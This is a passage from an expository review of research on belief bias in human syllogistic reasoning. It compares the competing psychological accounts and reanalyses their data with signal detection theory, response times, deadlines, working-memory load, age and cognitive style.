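The results for judgments of possibility are the most informative. A counterexample does not show that a conclusion is impossible, so disbelief should have had little effect on these judgments if it only made people search for counterexamples after building a first model. Confusion about necessity should not have mattered either, because people were not asked about necessity. Selective processing explains the result more easily, because a person who tries to make the conclusion false may never build the model that shows it is possible. The mental models account can also explain the result, but only by using its filter.

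Morley and colleagues used figural bias to investigate whether people start from the conclusion or the premises. Figural bias is a preference for a particular order of categories in the conclusion, which the second 1983 experiment had controlled for. Given that some artists are beekeepers and all beekeepers are chemists, people prefer to conclude that some artists are chemists rather than that some chemists are artists, although both follow. This preference suggests that they work forward from the premises. Figural bias appeared only in the two experiments in which people produced their own conclusions, and belief bias only in the two in which they judged a given conclusion.

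People judging a conclusion therefore seem to begin with it, as in the selective scrutiny and selective processing accounts. In the misinterpreted necessity and mental models accounts, they begin with the premises. However, Lambell and colleagues had found that seeing the conclusion first made people less logical, and concluded that people naturally reason forward, from premises to conclusion. These two sets of results are hard to reconcile. People probably reason in both directions, as the students in the 1983 study appeared to do when they thought aloud.

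### Transitive chains

Guyote and Sternberg's transitive-chain theory predicts the opposite interaction. As Trippas and colleagues describe it, people represent how the categories in each premise overlap, then combine these representations by matching them up. They do this whether or not the material is believable, but unbelievable material is harder to process and causes more mistakes.

A person solving the cigarette problem would combine what the premises imply about addictive things, cheap things and cigarettes. Because the conclusion is believable, the person should have a relatively good chance of noticing that it doesn't follow. More generally, the gap between how often people accept valid and invalid arguments should be larger when the conclusion is believable.

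In the 1983 study, counting both valid and invalid arguments, students were right about 59 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable and 73 percent when it was not. The corresponding figures from Lambell and colleagues are 52 and 65 percent. On the usual reading of the data, the main result is the opposite of what this theory predicts. But all five accounts depend on that reading, and researchers using signal detection theory have since disputed whether the interaction shows any difference in the quality of reasoning.

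### How long people spend on each problem

Several of these accounts predict similar acceptance rates, so researchers also measured how long people took and where they looked. The table gives the predictions they drew from each account. They did not test a prediction from transitive-chain theory.

| Account | Where people should spend more time |
|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | On arguments with unbelievable conclusions |
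| Misinterpreted necessity and metacognitive uncertainty | On invalid arguments |
| Mental models | On the premises after reading an unbelievable conclusion |
| Selective processing | No overall difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions |

In 2003 Thompson and others measured the total time people took to judge each syllogism. People spent longer on believable conclusions than on unbelievable ones, the opposite of what selective scrutiny predicts. Thompson's group suggested that people set themselves a time limit, allow more time when they like the conclusion, and reject the conclusion or go by belief if they run out. Stupple and Ball thought the measure too coarse because it did not separate time spent on the premises from time spent on the conclusion.

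Eye-tracking can distinguish between accounts of where belief enters the reasoning. Ball and Quayle (1999), in *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning*, recorded the eye movements of 20 psychology students while they judged syllogisms printed on cards. Recordings from three of the students were unusable. Each student saw one problem for each of the four combinations of validity and believability, along with some easier problems as a distraction. Their answers showed the usual interaction between validity and believability.

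For each problem, Ball and Quayle measured how long students looked at the premises before and after they first looked at the conclusion. On invalid problems, students looked at the premises for longer after reading the conclusion than before. On valid problems, the difference was smaller and in the other direction. Metacognitive uncertainty predicts this pattern. Students did not go back to the premises for longer after reading an unbelievable conclusion, which they should have done if disbelief prompts a search for counterexamples.

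The experiment had usable data from 17 participants and one problem of each kind, so it could easily have missed an effect of belief. Also, the valid problems began with a "some" premise and the invalid ones with a "no" premise, so students may have been responding to the wording rather than to validity.

Ball and others published another eye-tracking study in 2006, which had the same problem with the premises. The mental models account predicts that people will pay extra attention to unbelievable conclusions, and to the premises after reading such conclusions. According to Trippas, the study again found neither effect. It also gave no sign that people spent extra time constructing alternatives for invalid arguments, which counts against metacognitive uncertainty. People spent longer on problems with believable conclusions, as in the experiment by Thompson's group.

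To avoid confounding validity with wording, Stupple and Ball used both orders of premises for valid and invalid problems. A computer program hid the two premises and the conclusion. Students clicked on a statement to read it, and it disappeared when they moved the mouse away, so the program could record how long they spent on each one.

Believability had no overall effect on how long students spent on the premises or the conclusion. They spent longer on both when the argument was invalid, as misinterpreted necessity and metacognitive uncertainty predict. But they also spent longer on the premises of conflict problems (p = .003). When the argument was valid, they spent reliably longer on the premises if the conclusion was unbelievable. When it was invalid, they spent longer if the conclusion was believable, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = .12).

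Uncertainty about invalid arguments does not explain why people are slower on valid ones when they disbelieve the conclusion. Selective scrutiny does not explain why invalid arguments with believable conclusions take so long, since on that account people accept them without checking. Stupple and Ball preferred the idea that people process logic and belief at the same time and need longer to decide when the two give different answers. Robison and Unsworth likewise found that people were slower, as well as less accurate, on problems where logic and belief conflict.

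The extra time may come mainly from people who are good at logic. *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011) used response times to test selective processing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *What Is Logical Isn’t Always True*, the researchers divided participants into three groups by their scores on a logic test. The lowest-scoring group answered fastest and least accurately, and spent equal time on every kind of problem. The middle group took somewhat longer on invalid arguments with believable conclusions than on other problems. The highest-scoring group was the most accurate and took significantly longer on those arguments than on any others.

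The simplest form of selective processing does not predict this either. A situation that supports the conclusion of the cigarette problem is easy to find, and a person looking only for support should stop there. The best reasoners probably went on to look for a situation in which every addictive thing is a cigarette. Trippas and colleagues note that the theory's supporters have since extended it to include differences in ability. The averages from earlier experiments may therefore combine results from people who quickly accepted a believable conclusion and people who kept looking for a counterexample.

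## A lower threshold or worse discrimination

The logic-by-belief interaction is a pattern in raw percentages, and it may not mean that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. They might tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but have a lower threshold for accepting an argument when they do.

### Argument strength and the response threshold

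Trippas compares the problem to judging a doctor who looks for tumours in X-rays. A doctor who finds nearly every tumour may be good at reading X-rays, or may report a tumour in almost every patient. To find out which, we have to check how often the doctor reports tumours in people who have none. Signal detection theory, which began in radar research in the 1950s, separates the ability to tell a signal from noise from the willingness to report one. Psychologists later used it to study perception and memory. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives medical tests and criminal verdicts as further examples.

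Applied to syllogisms, the theory assumes that each argument gives a person some impression of how well its conclusion follows, which researchers call the argument's strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but a confusing valid argument can seem weaker than a smooth invalid one. In the standard version, the strengths of valid arguments form one bell curve and those of invalid arguments form another that overlaps it.

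People call an argument valid if its strength is above their response threshold. Accepting a valid argument is a hit, and accepting an invalid one is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more of both. Discrimination, the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments, depends on how far apart the two curves are. The usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, the unit of a bell curve's spread. A d′ of 0 means that the curves coincide and the person cannot tell valid from invalid arguments.

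Suppose a person has a d′ of 0.9 for both believable and unbelievable conclusions, and 0 on the scale is the average strength of an invalid argument. The person uses a threshold of −0.8 for believable conclusions and 0.5 for unbelievable ones. The table shows the percentage of arguments the person would accept.

| Conclusion | Threshold | Valid (%) | Invalid (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
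| Believable | −0.8 | 96 | 79 | 17 |
| Unbelievable | 0.5 | 66 | 31 | 35 |

The person discriminates equally well in both rows, even though validity appears to matter twice as much when the conclusion is unbelievable and the logic-by-belief interaction is 18 points. The difference between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments is smaller in the top row because, at a low threshold, the person already accepts nearly all the valid arguments, so lowering it further adds mostly invalid ones.

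### Why raw percentages can mislead

Researchers estimate d′ from acceptance rates with the formula d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre. In the top row of the table, z(0.96) − z(0.79) is roughly 0.9, and the same is true of the difference in the bottom row.

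A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the hit rate and false-alarm rate change together as the threshold moves and discrimination stays the same. The false-alarm rate is on the horizontal axis and the hit rate is on the vertical axis. A person who is guessing falls on the diagonal, and better discrimination bows the curve toward the top left corner. With a d′ of 0.9, false-alarm rates of 10, 31, 50 and 79 percent correspond to hit rates of about 35, 66, 82 and 96 percent. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is therefore 25, 35, 32 and 17 points, even though discrimination is the same at all four thresholds.

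Measuring reasoning by subtracting false alarms from hits assumes that the ROC is a straight line. If the difference stays constant as people become more willing to accept arguments, hits must rise one for one with false alarms. A person who accepted 66 percent of valid arguments and 31 percent of invalid ones would then have to accept 114 percent of valid ones when they accepted 79 percent of invalid ones, which is impossible. Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, point out that memory researchers have long made the same subtraction when they test whether people recognise words they have seen before, and that the ROC is rarely a straight line there either.

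Repeating an experiment does not solve this problem. If the true curve bends, a larger sample will make a spurious interaction more statistically significant. Many successful replications of the interaction may show only the effect of a lower threshold.

*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) shows that comparing conflict problems with other problems is even less informative about reasoning. H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, with a subscript for believable (B) or unbelievable (U) conclusions. When logic and belief agree, the proportion of correct answers is (H_B + 1 − F_U)/2. When they conflict, it is (H_U + 1 − F_B)/2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (H_B + F_B)/2 − (H_U + F_U)/2, which is how much more often people accept believable conclusions than unbelievable ones.

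In the first 1983 experiment, for example, accuracy was 92 percent when logic and belief agreed and 27 percent when they conflicted. Acceptance was likewise 92 percent for believable conclusions and 27 percent for unbelievable ones. Both comparisons measure the same thing, so the drop in accuracy is not separate evidence that conflict disrupts reasoning.

### Recalculating the 1983 results

The interaction in any particular study may still be real. Across the three 1983 experiments, students accepted 89 percent of valid and 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so d′ is 1.23 − 0.55, or a little under 0.7. With unbelievable conclusions, they accepted 56 and 10 percent, so d′ is 0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.4.

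On this measure, the students discriminated better and had a higher threshold when the conclusion was unbelievable. Assuming the answers are independent, the difference in discrimination is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the formula also assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread. If the strengths of valid arguments vary more than those of invalid ones, d′ comes out too high for people with a strict threshold and too low for people with a lenient one, which would exaggerate the difference found here.

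### Klauer's and Dube's groups

In 2000, Klauer, Musch and Naumer published the first sustained criticism of using raw percentages. They objected that a ten-point change from a low acceptance rate is not comparable with a ten-point change from a high one. Instead of subtracting percentages, they used a multinomial processing tree, a model in which people pass through a few separate mental states with certain probabilities.

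In a simple model, a person detects that a valid argument is valid with probability D, and otherwise guesses "valid" with probability g. The hit rate is D + (1 − D)g. If the person is equally good at detecting that an argument is invalid, the false-alarm rate is (1 − D)g. Belief can change D, which represents reasoning, or g, which represents willingness to answer "valid". Klauer's group estimated the two separately over a long series of experiments and concluded that belief affects both, as in their selective processing account.

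In this model, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate equals D, so the ROC is again a straight line. Dube, Rotello and Heit tested that assumption in 2010. They asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, then combined the answer and the rating into a scale from "surely invalid" to "surely valid". Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the hit and false-alarm rates for a very strict threshold. Adding the next most confident answers gives the rates for a slightly looser threshold, and continuing along the scale gives the rest of the points that trace the ROC.

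The curves bent, as signal detection theory predicts. In the second of the three experiments, people accepted 86 percent of valid and 61 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 68 and 32 percent with unbelievable ones. The standard analysis found the usual interaction, with validity making more difference when conclusions were unbelievable. But the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay along much the same curve, with the believable ones further up it. The acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.8 for believable conclusions and 0.9 for unbelievable ones.

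Dube's group then fitted a signal detection model to the data. Forcing discrimination to be equal for believable and unbelievable conclusions hardly worsened the fit, but forcing the thresholds to be equal worsened it significantly. They concluded that belief bias is only a response bias, meaning a shift in willingness to say "valid". If so, researchers had spent decades developing the selective scrutiny, mental models and selective processing accounts, along with their rivals, to explain a statistical artefact.

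Another of their experiments produced a similar pattern with abstract problems, half of which were valid. The experimenters told one group that 85 percent were valid and the other that 15 percent were. Rotello and Heit treat the first group's answers as if the conclusions were believable and the second group's as if they were unbelievable. On that basis, people were right on 74 percent of "no conflict" problems and 44 percent of "conflict" problems. A threshold that moves with expectations can therefore produce this part of the belief bias pattern even when the conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable.

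Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that a curved ROC from confidence ratings does not rule out separate mental states. A person who has detected that an argument is valid might still choose any of several confidence ratings, so the ROC could be curved for ratings but straight for plain "valid" and "invalid" answers. Their version of the processing-tree model, which allowed for this, fitted Dube's data better than the signal detection model did. According to their model, belief affected reasoning as well as response bias.

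Dube's group responded with simulations. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) reports that these indicated the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible and so could fit almost any data well. This is a fair objection to choosing the revised model because of its fit, but it does not show that belief has no effect on discrimination. Dube's evidence for the absence of an effect came from 110 people in two experiments.

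In 2014, Heit and Rotello cast further doubt on the older evidence with simulations that resampled reasoning data and compared the conclusions researchers would draw from raw differences and from d′. Both measures often led to the same wrong answer, and d′ did so only slightly less often. This was apparently because valid arguments varied more in strength than invalid ones, so the ordinary formula for d′ did not apply. If so, researchers could not safely reanalyse decades of plain "valid" and "invalid" answers and would have to repeat the experiments with confidence ratings.

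### Choosing between two arguments

Another way to remove the threshold is a forced-choice procedure, in which people see two arguments and choose the valid one. If both conclusions are equally believable, a general inclination to accept believable conclusions doesn't favor either argument, so people have to choose whichever seems stronger. With a d′ of 0.9, they should be right about 74 percent of the time, which is also the proportion of the graph under the corresponding ROC curve.

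*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Verde and Handley, 2014) reports five experiments, whose results depended on how the syllogisms were shown. In the first two, people saw both syllogisms together, and belief had no detectable effect. In the third, people could see only one set of premises at a time, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. The fourth and fifth replicated this effect, which depended on people's cognitive ability and on their analytic cognitive style, meaning how inclined they are to think a problem through.

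This is some of the best evidence that belief can change discrimination, because a shift in the threshold cannot explain it. It also fits the idea that people normally evaluate a single argument by trying to support or refute its conclusion. When they see two arguments together, they can compare the premises directly instead, and may rely less on their beliefs. But the first two experiments show that the effect easily disappears.

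Ability mattered in experiments with confidence ratings too. In 2013, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that belief consistently moved the threshold but affected discrimination only under some conditions, such as when the syllogisms were complex, people had unlimited time and their cognitive ability was higher. In their study of fluency, 76 students judged 64 syllogisms each, half of the students reading them in a clear font and half in a faint, italic one. Discrimination, measured with a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, was significantly lower for believable conclusions (0.57) than for unbelievable ones (0.76, p = .006).

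In the clear font, higher-ability students scored 1.00 for believable conclusions and 1.48 for unbelievable ones, while lower-ability students scored 0.56 and 0.60. In the hard font, the higher-ability students' two scores were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.76. Each subgroup had only about 20 students, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

### The 2018 meta-analysis

Pooling answers from different people can distort an ROC. Trippas and colleagues give an example of two people who both have a d′ of 1, but whose thresholds are 1.5 and 0. The first accepts 31 percent of valid arguments and 7 percent of invalid ones, and the second accepts 84 and 50 percent. Their average rates are 57 and 28 percent, which give a d′ of 0.76, lower than either person's. If people differ more in their thresholds for one kind of conclusion than for the other, pooling can create a false difference in discrimination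 or hide a real one.

Pooling easy and hard arguments causes another distortion. Suppose that half the valid arguments have an average strength of 1 and the other half an average of 3, all with a spread of 1. An analysis that treats them as a single group will estimate a spread of 1.32. Valid arguments will then seem to vary more in strength than invalid ones, and the ordinary formula for d′ will seem unsafe, even though each kind of argument satisfies the formula's assumptions. The same happens if the arguments are alike but some people are better reasoners than others.

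To avoid these problems, Trippas and colleagues collected the individual answers from 22 datasets with confidence ratings, covering 993 people. Their model estimated how each study, person and form of syllogism differed from the average. It also used data from the whole group to make the estimates for individuals more stable, because each person had given few answers of any one kind.

The spread of strengths was nearly the same for valid and invalid arguments. The ratio of the two spreads was 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, and both 95 percent intervals included 1. When Trippas and colleagues ignored the differences between people and between syllogisms, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and its interval excluded 1. This probably explains why earlier researchers had thought the spreads unequal. To check that the data could reveal unequal spreads,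 Trippas and colleagues simulated answers with a true ratio of 1.5, and the model's estimates were close to that value.

They also tested the result without confidence ratings. If the spreads are equal, the ROC is symmetrical, and people should be as good at finding one valid argument among invalid ones as one invalid argument among valid ones. They recruited 125 people online and gave them sets of two, three or four abstract syllogisms. People found the valid argument 64, 43 and 38 percent of the time and the invalid one 60, 43 and 34 percent of the time. The overall difference was small enough to be consistent with symmetry.

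So researchers can use the ordinary d′ on old data after all, as long as they allow for differences between people and between arguments. This does not hold for very easy syllogisms, which almost everyone judges correctly.

As for belief, the meta-analysis found little or no average effect on discrimination. The published estimates are 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. These seem to omit a factor of √2 that appears in the paper's own formula:

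d_a = √2 × (μ_V − μ_I) / √(σ_V² + σ_I²)

Here μ is the average strength of valid (V) or invalid (I) arguments and σ is its spread. When the spreads are equal, d_a is the same as d′. For believable conclusions, the reported averages are 1.05 and 0.62 and the spreads are 0.50 and 0.47, so d_a is about 0.89. For unbelievable conclusions, the averages are 0.79 and 0.32 and the spreads are 0.51 and 0.47, so d_a is about 0.96. The correction raises both estimates in the same proportion, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

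Trippas and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 7.34 in favour of no difference, meaning that the data made a difference within 0.01 of zero on their scale about seven times as probable as it was before. The evidence against a large average effect is good. But a modest effect is still possible, because the 95 percent intervals on the usual scale run from about 0.65 to 1.10 for believable conclusions and from 0.74 to 1.17 for unbelievable ones.

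The finding of equal spreads makes the 1983 results harder to dismiss. A single ROC curve could pass through both pairs of acceptance rates only if the strengths of valid arguments varied about 1.7 times as much as those of invalid ones, and the meta-analysis found no ratio close to that. Calculating d′ in the same way for the replication by Lambell and colleagues gives about 0.1 for believable conclusions and 0.8 for unbelievable ones. In Stupple and Ball's experiment, d′ is about 0.2 for believable conclusions and 0.9 for unbelievable ones with the easier arrangement of premises, but about 0.9 for both with the harder one.

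These calculations are rough because they use pooled answers, but they suggest that some experiments produce a real difference in discrimination and others do not. One possible reason is the number of syllogisms each person judged. Students in 1983 judged four or eight, and some of Klauer's participants judged eight, whereas people in the confidence-rating studies judged many more, often 64. Trippas and colleagues suggest that people may approach the task differently when they expect a long session. The narrow range of syllogisms is also a limitation, since 21 of the 22 datasets drew on the same 16 forms.

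### Analytic and intuitive reasoners

The average effect of belief on discrimination can also be near zero because opposite effects in different people cancel out. Suppose half the people in a study have a d′ of 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.1 for unbelievable ones, and the other half have the reverse. The average d′ is 0.9 for both kinds of conclusion, so belief appears to have no effect on discrimination, although it affects everyone's.

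Trippas and colleagues looked for such a pattern in one of their largest datasets, in which 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and people have to work out how long 5 workers would take to make 5 widgets. Many people think of 5 days, but each worker needs 100 days to make one widget, so the answer is 100 days. The researchers classed the 111 people who solved at least one problem as analytic and the 71 who solved none as intuitive. The table shows each group's d′ on the syllogisms, with 95 percent intervals.

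| Group | Believable conclusions | Unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic (111 people) | 0.91 (0.81 to 1.02) | 1.38 (1.20 to 1.56) |
| Intuitive (71 people) | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69) |

Analytic reasoners discriminated much better when the conclusion was unbelievable. One would expect this if they looked for counterexamples to conclusions they disbelieved, as in the mental models account. Intuitive reasoners did slightly worse with unbelievable conclusions. Trippas and colleagues compare this to transitive-chain theory, in which unbelievable material is harder to process, but acknowledge that the pattern is far from clear.

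The comparison with transitive-chain theory is weak, because the intuitive group's difference is only 0.06 and the intervals overlap almost completely. It is safer to say that belief had no clear effect on how well this group discriminated. The two groups' effects do not cancel out in this dataset either. The average d′, weighted by group size, is about 0.77 for believable conclusions and 1.03 for unbelievable ones. The effects would cancel completely only if there were about eight intuitive people for every analytic one. It is more likely that averaging dilutes a real effect in some people with little or no effect in others.

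Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test also depend partly on numerical skill and effort, so the split does not establish that a reflective style causes the difference. But it agrees with the studies of cognitive ability and with the forced-choice experiments. Dube's group were probably right about the average person in their experiments and wrong to conclude that belief affects only the response. In the older theories, everyone shows an effect that may occur mainly in better reasoners.

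### Moving the threshold or the strengths

Even when discrimination is equal, signal detection theory allows two explanations of why people accept believable conclusions more often. They may lower their threshold, or they may find all arguments for believable conclusions stronger, valid and invalid alike. Lowering the threshold by 1.3 has exactly the same effect on acceptance rates as raising both bell curves by 1.3. Klauer and Kellen had raised the second explanation, and memory research gives some reason to take it seriously, since people often fail to adjust their threshold from one item to the next. In most belief bias experiments, the first explanation would require them to do so each time a believable conclusion followed an unbelievable one.

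In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) tried to separate the explanations. In their first experiment, 38 students judged both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the second, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if belief changes how strong arguments seem, each group in the second experiment should place its threshold in the same position relative to the arguments it sees, and the difference in acceptance rates should disappear.

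They also dealt with the worry that people react to false premises instead of to the conclusion. The category shared by the premises was a nonsense word, so nobody had prior beliefs about it, as in "no beers are krabbers; some krabbers are drinks; so some drinks are not beers". The unbelievable conclusions were also much less believable than those used in 1983, with an average rating of 1.59 on a scale from 1 to 5.

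| Experiment | Conclusion | Valid accepted (%) | Invalid accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same students saw both | Believable | 83 | 56 |
| | Unbelievable | 71 | 37 |
| Separate groups | Believable | 82 | 58 |
| | Unbelievable | 75 | 34 |

The difference remained. Stephens and colleagues fitted a model in which people first answer "valid" or "invalid" and then rate their confidence from a noisy memory of the argument's strength. In both experiments, the model fitted about as well when discrimination had to be equal for believable and unbelievable conclusions, but much worse when the thresholds had to be equal. They concluded that people demand stronger evidence before endorsing a conclusion they find unbelievable. A longer version of the work, *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019), has this conclusion as its title.

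The evidence for equal discrimination is weaker in the second experiment than in the first. The raw rates from the separate groups give a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.1 for unbelievable ones, so the finding of equal discrimination depends on the more complicated model. Stephens and colleagues also fitted that model to each experiment as a whole, which risks distortions from pooling different people.

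The design also does not fully rule out a change in argument strength. It assumes that people set their threshold relative to the arguments they see. They might instead take a fixed idea of how convincing an argument has to be from everyday life, or from the four abstract practice problems that everyone solved first. If believable conclusions then made every argument seem stronger, the group that saw only believable conclusions would still accept more arguments.

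## Fast belief and slow logic

A signal detection model can locate a person's threshold but doesn't describe the thinking behind the answer. The usual account of that thinking is dual-process theory, which divides it into two types. Type 1 processing starts automatically and needs little working memory, while Type 2 processing depends on working memory and is usually slower. Evans and Stanovich (2013) define the difference by working memory rather than speed. They add that Type 2 processing supports hypothetical thinking, which in a syllogism means reasoning from a premise without having to believe it.

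### A quick answer and a possible correction

*Dual Processing in Reasoning* (De Neys, 2006) gives this example of a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion: all mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales can walk. In the standard account, a person who reads the conclusion immediately recognises that whales can't walk, and Type 1 processing produces the answer "no". The person may give that answer, or Type 2 processing may begin. If it does, the person supposes that all mammals can walk, works out that whales must then be able to walk too, and changes the answer to "yes". This correction fails if the person has too little time, working memory or motivation to complete it. Psychologists call the account default-interventionist, because the first answer stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes.

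In a simple version of the account, a person completes the correction on a proportion p of problems and goes by belief on the rest. The person will then be right on a proportion p of conflict problems and on all no-conflict problems, where belief gives the right answer. Anything that lowers p should therefore reduce accuracy only on conflict problems. If hurried or distracted people were just guessing more, their accuracy would move toward 50 percent on both kinds.

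This version does not produce the logic-by-belief interaction. If p is 0.4, the person accepts all valid arguments and 60 percent of invalid ones when the conclusions are believable. When the conclusions are unbelievable, the person accepts 40 percent of valid arguments and no invalid ones. Validity therefore raises acceptance by 40 percentage points in both cases. To explain the interaction, the account needs another assumption, such as the search for refutations in selective processing.

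It would also be a mistake to equate Type 1 processing with error and Type 2 processing with logic. Evans and Stanovich make this point, as does *When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016). Belief often gives the right answer, and people can put effort into justifying a wrong one, as some of the students in the 1983 study seem to have done.

### A ten-second deadline

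In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes compared people who had to judge syllogisms within ten seconds with people who had no such deadline. The deadline increased belief bias and reduced logically correct answers, and both effects were substantial and statistically significant. According to Trippas, people under the deadline also no longer reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions than about believable ones.

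These results fit the standard account, but a general loss of discrimination could produce similar ones. Suppose a person's threshold is one standard deviation below the midpoint between the two strength curves when the conclusion is believable, and one above it when the conclusion is unbelievable. The table shows what happens if a deadline lowers d′ from 1.5 to 0.5 and the thresholds stay the same.

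| | d′ = 1.5 | d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict problems correct (%) | 40 | 23 |
| No-conflict problems correct (%) | 96 | 89 |
| Extra acceptance of believable conclusions (points) | 56 | 67 |

Accuracy falls by 17 points on conflict problems but only 7 on no-conflict problems, so belief appears to have more influence, although the person relies on it no more than before. A deadline could also move the thresholds further apart without affecting discrimination.

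Trippas repeated the deadline experiment with confidence ratings. He gave 86 students 64 difficult syllogisms each, and about half of the students had a ten-second deadline for each one, shown by a red bar running down at the top of the screen. The deadline cut the average time per problem from about 11 seconds to just under 7, but it had no significant effect on discrimination or on the threshold.

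Trippas's acceptance rates imply that students without a deadline were right on 54 percent of conflict problems and 66 percent of no-conflict problems, compared with about 49 and 67 percent for students with one. The difference is in the direction the standard account predicts, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Students without a deadline were also not far above guessing, which left little room for a deadline to lower accuracy.

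A deadline also reduces reading time. People can judge whether a conclusion is believable by reading it alone, but to judge whether it follows they also need to read both premises. Someone in a hurry may not take in both, and would then have little except belief to go on. An increase in belief-based answers under a deadline is therefore weak evidence for two types of processing.

### Remembering dots

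De Neys tried to occupy working memory directly. He tested 308 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven on four conflict and four no-conflict syllogisms. Before each one, two groups saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds, which they had to reproduce after answering. One group's pattern was four scattered dots, which is demanding to remember, and the other's was three dots in a row, which is easy. A third group had no dots to remember.

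Accuracy on conflict problems fell steadily as the load increased. On no-conflict problems, accuracy was high in every group and the load had no detectable effect. Because De Neys assigned the students to groups at random, the experiment is better evidence that working memory matters than a correlation between memory and reasoning would be.

The students had also taken a test of working-memory capacity in which they did simple sums while trying to remember unrelated words. De Neys used their scores to examine whether some people never engage in Type 2 processing on these problems. If people with low capacity went only by belief, the dots would have no logical reasoning to disrupt. The heavy load lowered accuracy on conflict problems by 22 percent in the lowest third, 16 percent in the middle third and 13 percent in the highest. The differences between these drops were not significant, and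 accuracy fell by 23 percent even in the lowest fifth. De Neys concluded that nearly everyone in such a sample tries to reason logically, and that people with more capacity succeed more often.

This seems right, though all the participants were university students. The evidence that the load affected only the resolution of conflict is weaker. De Neys argued that if the dots had interfered with reading, they would have lowered accuracy on no-conflict problems too. But a student who misread the premises could still get a no-conflict problem right by reading the conclusion and going by belief. Accuracy on these problems was also near its ceiling, so, as in the calculation about deadlines, a general decline in discrimination would have shown up mainly on conflict problems.

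Studies without a memory load also find that people with more working memory are better at resisting belief bias. Robison and Unsworth linked higher capacity to less belief bias in their two larger samples. In *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning* (2021), Wasielewski, Rydzewska and Sedek tested 115 high-school students and found that those with low capacity were much less accurate. Depressed mood made little difference to students with high capacity, but those with low capacity did worse when their mood was low, especially on conflict problems.

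Wasielewski and colleagues also worried that plainly false premises would discourage students from reasoning at all, so they set the unbelievable arguments in a garden with radical genetic changes, where grapes could plausibly glow in the dark.

### Older adults

Working memory declines with age, so the standard account predicts that older people will do worse on conflict problems. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 people aged 60 to 78 with 48 people aged 18 to 25. Each person judged 24 syllogisms in which the letter "A" replaced the category shared by the premises. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

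| Problem | Older adults | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 96 | 92 |
| Valid, unbelievable (conflict) | 24 | 89 |
| Invalid, believable (conflict) | 19 | 76 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 96 | 81 |

The older adults almost always went by belief. Judging from their answers, they accepted about 88 percent of believable conclusions and 14 percent of unbelievable ones, while the young adults accepted 58 and 54 percent. The older group did slightly better on no-conflict problems, where belief leads to the right answer, as one would expect if they rarely tried to override their beliefs.

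Ding and colleagues report no significant effect on their index of belief in either group, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The discrepancy seems to arise because they calculated the index from correct answers, whereas the usual index uses acceptances. Their "interaction index" is in effect a measure of belief bias with the sign reversed, and it is very large for the older adults.

The older adults relied more on belief and were also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. On the pooled rates, d′, which measures this ability, was about 2.1 for the young adults with both believable and unbelievable conclusions, and about 0.9 or 1.0 for the older adults.

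Working memory and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) together accounted for about half of the age difference on conflict problems. But the two groups also differed in education, and adjusting for this reduced the age difference considerably without removing it. The older adults averaged fewer than ten years of education, whereas those in the previous studies averaged more than 14. In an earlier study by De Neys and Van Gelder, older adults also did worse than young adults on conflict problems, but did equally well on the others. Age probably increases belief bias, but the large gap that Ding and colleagues found is unlikely to be typical.

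### Ability and thinking style

Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who did much of the early work on individual differences in reasoning, found that people with higher cognitive ability did better on conflict problems but not on no-conflict problems. They argued that if the most able people tend to give the logical answer, that is some reason to think logic is the right standard for these tasks. De Neys thought a better defence was that even people who usually fail appear to be trying to follow logic.

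A person who can reason well may still not make the effort. In *Better but still biased* (2015), Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues tried to separate ability from analytic style. They tested 191 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada and had complete data for 182. They measured ability with vocabulary, arithmetic and simple probability problems, and style with the Cognitive Reflection Test and similar problems. The table gives the percentage of syllogisms each half of the sample judged correctly, calculated from the published acceptance rates.

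| Group | Conflict | No-conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ability | 59 | 77 |
| Lower ability | 43 | 75 |
| More analytic style | 61 | 75 |
| Less analytic style | 42 | 76 |

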